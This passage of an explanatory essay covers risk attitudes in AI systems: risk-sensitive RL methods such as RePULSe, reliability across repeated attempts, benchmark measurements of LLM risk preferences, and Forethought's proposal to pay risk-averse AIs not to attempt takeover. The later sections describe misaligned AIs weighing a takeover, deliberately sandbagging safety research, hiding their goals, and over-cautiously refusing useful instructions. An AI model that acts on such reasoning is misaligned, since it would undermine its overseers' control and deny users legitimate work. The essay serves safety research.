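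However, "the worst 20%" covers much more than rare disasters. Liu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt, so this tail contains 13 of them, and a failure that happens once in 10,000 responses would rarely appear. They also leave open how an operator should choose α. Since anyone who can raise α can make the model less careful, they recommend that operators in fields such as medicine limit users to a range that has passed testing.

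### Searching for bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues deal with the shortage of bad examples by training a second language model to produce them. Their method, RePULSe, aims to sample each response with a probability proportional to

p(response) × exp(-β × reward)

where p is the main model's current probability. With β = 1, a one-in-a-million response whose reward is 10 points below the rest would make up about 2% of these samples. The method then combines two changes to the main model: ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, and a second update, with weight w, lowers the probability of the bad samples.

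The sampling formula is the exponential re-weighting that an entropic-risk adversary would choose. The link goes further, because the gradient of the entropic score is -1/β times the average gradient of ln(probability) under that re-weighting. The combined update therefore follows the gradient of

average reward + wβ × entropic score

with the entropic score calculated for each prompt and then averaged. So RePULSe mixes the mean with exponential utility, much as other designers mix the mean with CVaR, and its second model supplies the rare samples that an entropic estimate needs.

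In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe continued to a much lower final value. The average reward was nearly the same for all methods. This fits the argument that, for a single prompt, caution doesn't reduce average reward when nothing penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour.

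The larger tests used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and 20,000 prompts, some written to provoke bad behaviour. They included a KL penalty, so improving the average return could conflict with improving the tail. A response counted as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold, for example -7 on a scale from about -10 to 10. All methods could draw the same number of samples, so RePULSe updated the main model only half as often as the others. It still gave a better trade-off between average return and the chance of a bad response. With the smaller model, the trade-off was better only where that chance was already low.

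RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack with an algorithm that searches for text to add to a prompt. The evidence is thin because it comes from only ten prompts.

The tests can't confirm protection against one-in-a-million failures. Each trained version of the larger model produced 10,000 test responses, and even if none had failed, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. RePULSe did worse than the standard methods when a weaker KL penalty left the main model far from fully trained, because the missing updates then mattered more. A better original model might leave the second model with too few bad responses to learn from. And if developers used the method with a powerful model, leaking the second model would be dangerous.

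### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

The sign of β matters when a model tries the same task several times. One success in eight attempts is enough if a proof checker can pick out a correct answer, but all eight have to succeed if every attempt affects a customer. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds on all eight only 43% of the time. To succeed on all eight 90% of the time, it needs a 98.7% chance of success on each.

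With graded scores, one way of writing a program might always score 60 while another scores 20 or 100 with equal probability, so both average 60. In eight attempts, the variable method will almost certainly score 100 at least once and 20 at least once. Judging by the best attempt therefore favours the variable method, as a negative β does, while judging by the worst favours the steady method, as a positive β does.

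With pass-or-fail tasks, β instead changes which tasks training concentrates on. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a 10% success rate, and half are easy, with an 80% success rate. Further training can add 10 percentage points to either group. In this table, a success is worth 1 point, and the entropic scores are calculated for each task and then averaged:

| Result | Improve hard tasks to 20% | Improve easy tasks to 90% |
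|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in eight | 91.6% | 78.5% |
| Eight successes in eight | 8.4% | 21.5% |
| Score at β = -2 (risk-seeking) | 0.658 | 0.601 |
| Score at β = 2 (cautious) | 0.342 | 0.399 |

Risk-seeking training focuses on hard tasks and raises the chance of at least one success, while cautious training focuses on easy tasks and raises the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts. At β = 2, a cautious setting, a one-point gain in success rate on a nearly mastered task counts up to 7.4 times as much as the same gain on a task the agent never solves. At β = -2, the ratio is reversed.

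These results depend on scoring each task separately. If the designer instead applies exponential utility to the total number of successes in eight attempts at a randomly chosen task, the preference reverses. At β = 2, improving the hard tasks scores about 1.1 and improving the easy ones about 0.7, because improving the hard tasks makes a total of zero less likely. A designer who wants reliability on every attempt could therefore choose a positive β and still get the wrong behaviour.

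A benchmark's average success rate doesn't measure how consistently an agent solves the same task. An agent that averages 50% might have a 50% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others. One attempt per task can't distinguish these cases. With two attempts per task, the first agent succeeds both times on about 25% of tasks and the second on 50%. An evaluation meant to measure reliability should therefore repeat each task and report the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeds.

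### Risk attitudes that nobody set

Most language models used as agents have no explicit β. Their attitude to risk comes from training, so researchers have to measure it from the models' choices. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* by finding each model's certainty equivalent for simple gambles.

The basic gamble pays 20 tokens (units in a game, not pieces of text) or nothing with equal probability. The alternative is a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. Each model faced every choice 50 times, and the researchers estimated the sure amount at which it switched away from the gamble. A risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5, presumably because it takes the sure amount when it equals the gamble's average payoff of 10.

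OpenAI's full-size models moved closer to risk-neutral over time. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, while GPT-5.1 reached 9.29 and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49. The smaller models changed less consistently. A smaller version of GPT-4.1 was slightly risk-seeking at 10.02, while one of GPT-5.4 was cautious at 7.06. By GPT-5.6, all sizes were within about half a token of risk-neutral.

Newer models also gave steadier answers when the researchers changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options and the wording of the question. Answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, and its certainty equivalent moved by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the researchers presented all the sure amounts together or one at a time.

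Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both trends occur because newer models calculate the expected value, which stays the same however the question is worded. Older models were closer to risk neutral when the format made the calculation easy, for instance when they could reason before answering. Models also gave steady answers without relying on this calculation in scenarios where a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. There they were cautious and seemed to treat the threshold as a line they must not cross.

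Four models moved further from neutrality when the sums of money were large. Each gamble was equally likely to pay 50% more or 50% less than its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average to avoid the gamble at $10, and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to about 8%. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral at every amount.

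No single β fits this pattern. Giving up 5% at $10 implies a β of about 0.04 per dollar. An agent with that β would value the $10 million gamble at barely more than its worst outcome, giving up almost 50%. Giving up 15% at $10 million implies a β of about 0.00000013 per dollar. The implied β falls by a factor of roughly 300,000 as the stakes rise by a factor of a million, so anyone who measured it on small gambles would badly misjudge the model's behaviour on large ones.

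*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found more consistency by comparing models with each other. It measured how strongly each model reacts to rising risk and how cautious its decisions are. Most models kept their position relative to the others across very different tasks. Both findings can be true, because a model can remain the most cautious of a group even if its own degree of caution changes a great deal.

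The benchmark's main gap is that it doesn't test rare disasters. All its gambles have even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues call for tests with very small probabilities of extreme outcomes. A model that is risk-neutral about an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing may not be risk-neutral about a 1% chance of losing a robot. The choices were also hypothetical, and nobody has yet shown that they predict how willing a model is to break rules or take dangerous shortcuts when it works as an agent.

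### Matching the user or keeping a common standard

Rethink Priorities, the research group behind the benchmark, considers an agent misaligned with its user if it takes more or less risk than the user's goals call for, even if it understands the task perfectly. On this view, an investor's assistant and a retiree's assistant should behave differently with the same information.

A common standard has advantages too. Mikaelson and colleagues note that the more an agent's attitude changes with context, the less a test can predict about its behaviour elsewhere. They also note that taking risks on someone else's behalf raises special ethical concerns. And an agent usually has to guess the user's attitude. The benchmark shows how much those guesses vary, using the same gamble with different recipients:

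| Model | Tokens for itself | Tokens for a person | Tokens for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models tested distinguished between recipients, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient. Kimi K3 would give up about a fifth of a gamble's average payoff so that a person could avoid the risk. This may suit a typical person, since people tend to dislike risk, but it wastes money for a user who can afford to lose. GPT-5.6 Sol has the opposite problem because it treats all recipients the same.

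Attaching consequences to the tokens, such as money for a person or computing power for an AI, reliably changed choices in 20 of the 42 comparisons that met the researchers' quality checks. In 18 of those 20, choices shifted towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol again didn't respond.

A reasonable compromise is to let users choose how cautious a model is, within limits that protect other people, as with the caution setting for self-driving cars. Getting the setting right matters more if models are becoming more extreme, as Mikaelson and colleagues fear. They found that Claude Opus 5.5, released after Opus 5, was so cautious that it very often refused to choose, while several competing models ignored almost everything except the numbers.

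### Forethought's case for AIs that prefer a small sure payment

The approaches so far aim to make AI systems cautious about their users' outcomes. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes making them cautious about their own resources, such as money and computing power, as a safeguard in case training gives them the wrong goals. Its example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If the AI's developers would modify it or shut it down for pursuing that goal, it has little to lose by trying to seize control. The developers could give it something to lose by paying it to cooperate.

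But paying a risk-neutral AI could be impossibly expensive. If it thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, it will refuse any offer worth less than half the universe. Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to have exponential utility over their wealth w:

u(w) = 1 - exp(-βw)

This differs from the earlier formula only by an added constant. With Forethought's example setting of β = 0.01 per dollar, such an AI would value an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it would choose a sure $40 instead. It would make the same choice for any β above about 0.0082.

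The utility can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth no more than that. Suppose the AI gives a takeover a probability s of success, expects nothing if it fails, and believes with probability p that the promised payment will arrive. It then prefers cooperation if the payment exceeds

(1/β) × ln[ p/(p - s) ]

With s = 50% and p = 51%, this comes to $394 in whole dollars. Forethought converts that into about 10 cents a day, assuming the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. If the AI were 90% sure of payment, about $81 would be enough. If s is at least as large as p, no payment is enough.

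### Why Forethought chose exponential utility

Several features of exponential utility that can be drawbacks in a delivery robot become advantages here. Utility levels off for very large gains, so a bigger prize hardly makes a takeover more tempting to the AI. The AI doesn't take more risk as its savings grow, and it can't justify a risk it would otherwise reject by considering many repetitions or many copies of itself. Trainers can also tell whether it chose correctly without knowing how much it thinks it owns.

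The choice of β leaves some room for error. With β = 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral for gambles of $1,000, and the payment needed in the first example rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks paying this much could still be worthwhile for a very capable system. If β exceeds about 0.072, however, the AI becomes so cautious that it prefers a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394 by working. The example setting of 0.01 avoids this problem.

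A cautious AI could still take sensible risks with a user's money, because the employer can design its pay to encourage them. For instance, if a task's reward runs from 0 to 1, the employer could pay

-100 × ln(1 - 0.9 × reward) dollars

This gives about $60 for a reward of 0.5 and $230 for a reward of 1. The AI's utility from the payment is then exactly 0.9 times the reward, so maximising its expected utility also maximises the expected reward. Forethought proposes using such payment rules during training, so that the same exercises teach both skill and caution. It also suggests offering AIs real gambles, such as a choice between a sure $4 and a 50% chance of $10, and letting them spend their winnings subject to safety checks.

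Developers could also pay a misaligned AI to do good safety research. Without payment, it might deliberately do the research poorly, because good research would reduce its chance of taking over. In Forethought's example, completing a task lowers that chance from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would demand almost 2% of the universe to complete the task, while a risk-averse AI with β = 0.01 would accept $1.99. Developers could likewise offer money to any AI that reveals its real goals.

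### Objections to the proposal

The deal depends on whether the AI thinks it is more likely to succeed at a takeover or to be paid, and offering more money can't change which is more likely. An AI that is 52% sure that a takeover would succeed and 51% sure of being paid will rebel however much it is offered. Forethought accepts that the method fails for AIs confident of winning, and hopes to use it with earlier, weaker AIs that could help make their successors safe.

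Trust is also hard to establish, because developers control almost everything an AI sees and often test it with fake offers. Forethought recommends public commitments, a record of real payments and a communication channel that never carries fake offers. If an AI believes its developers more than outsiders, a rival can't outbid them just by promising more. An AI might use its pay to gain power, but Forethought argues that a few cents or dollars would add little to the influence AIs will have through their work.

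The problem is harder if the AI also cares about events in the world. An AI that was cautious about human welfare might refuse a very useful instruction because it slightly raised the chance of a terrible future. In an extreme case, it might try to cause human extinction to rule out something worse. Paying the AI helps only if it expects to receive and spend the payment even in the bad future. If it had a 90% chance of doing so, it would tolerate an instruction that made the catastrophe about ten times as likely, but not one that made it a thousand times as likely. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of caution with the unrestricted goal of maximising welfare. Goals based on following instructions within fixed limits are better suited to it.

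The largest uncertainty is whether a model that learned caution from small gambles would stay cautious if it had a real chance of taking over the world, which nobody can safely test. Forethought reports that in its first experiments, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical gambles with astronomical stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to have a cautious character, and the caution extended to situations unlike those in training. The amount of training text mattered most. The paper leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to buy the models' cooperation.

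Mikaelson and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt Forethought's proposal, which needs a β that stays roughly constant from $10 to the value of the universe. The implied β of current models falls steeply as the stakes grow. If that pattern continued, an AI would choose a share of the universe over $394. The general trend towards risk neutrality also counts against the proposal. However, these models were not trained in exponential utility, so the results show how far developers would have to change the models' behaviour without showing that the change is impossible.

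Even if an AI became very cautious about its own money, that caution would protect users from only one kind of danger. The AI could still send the robot through the yard, because it might not be as cautious about a wreck that somebody else pays for.
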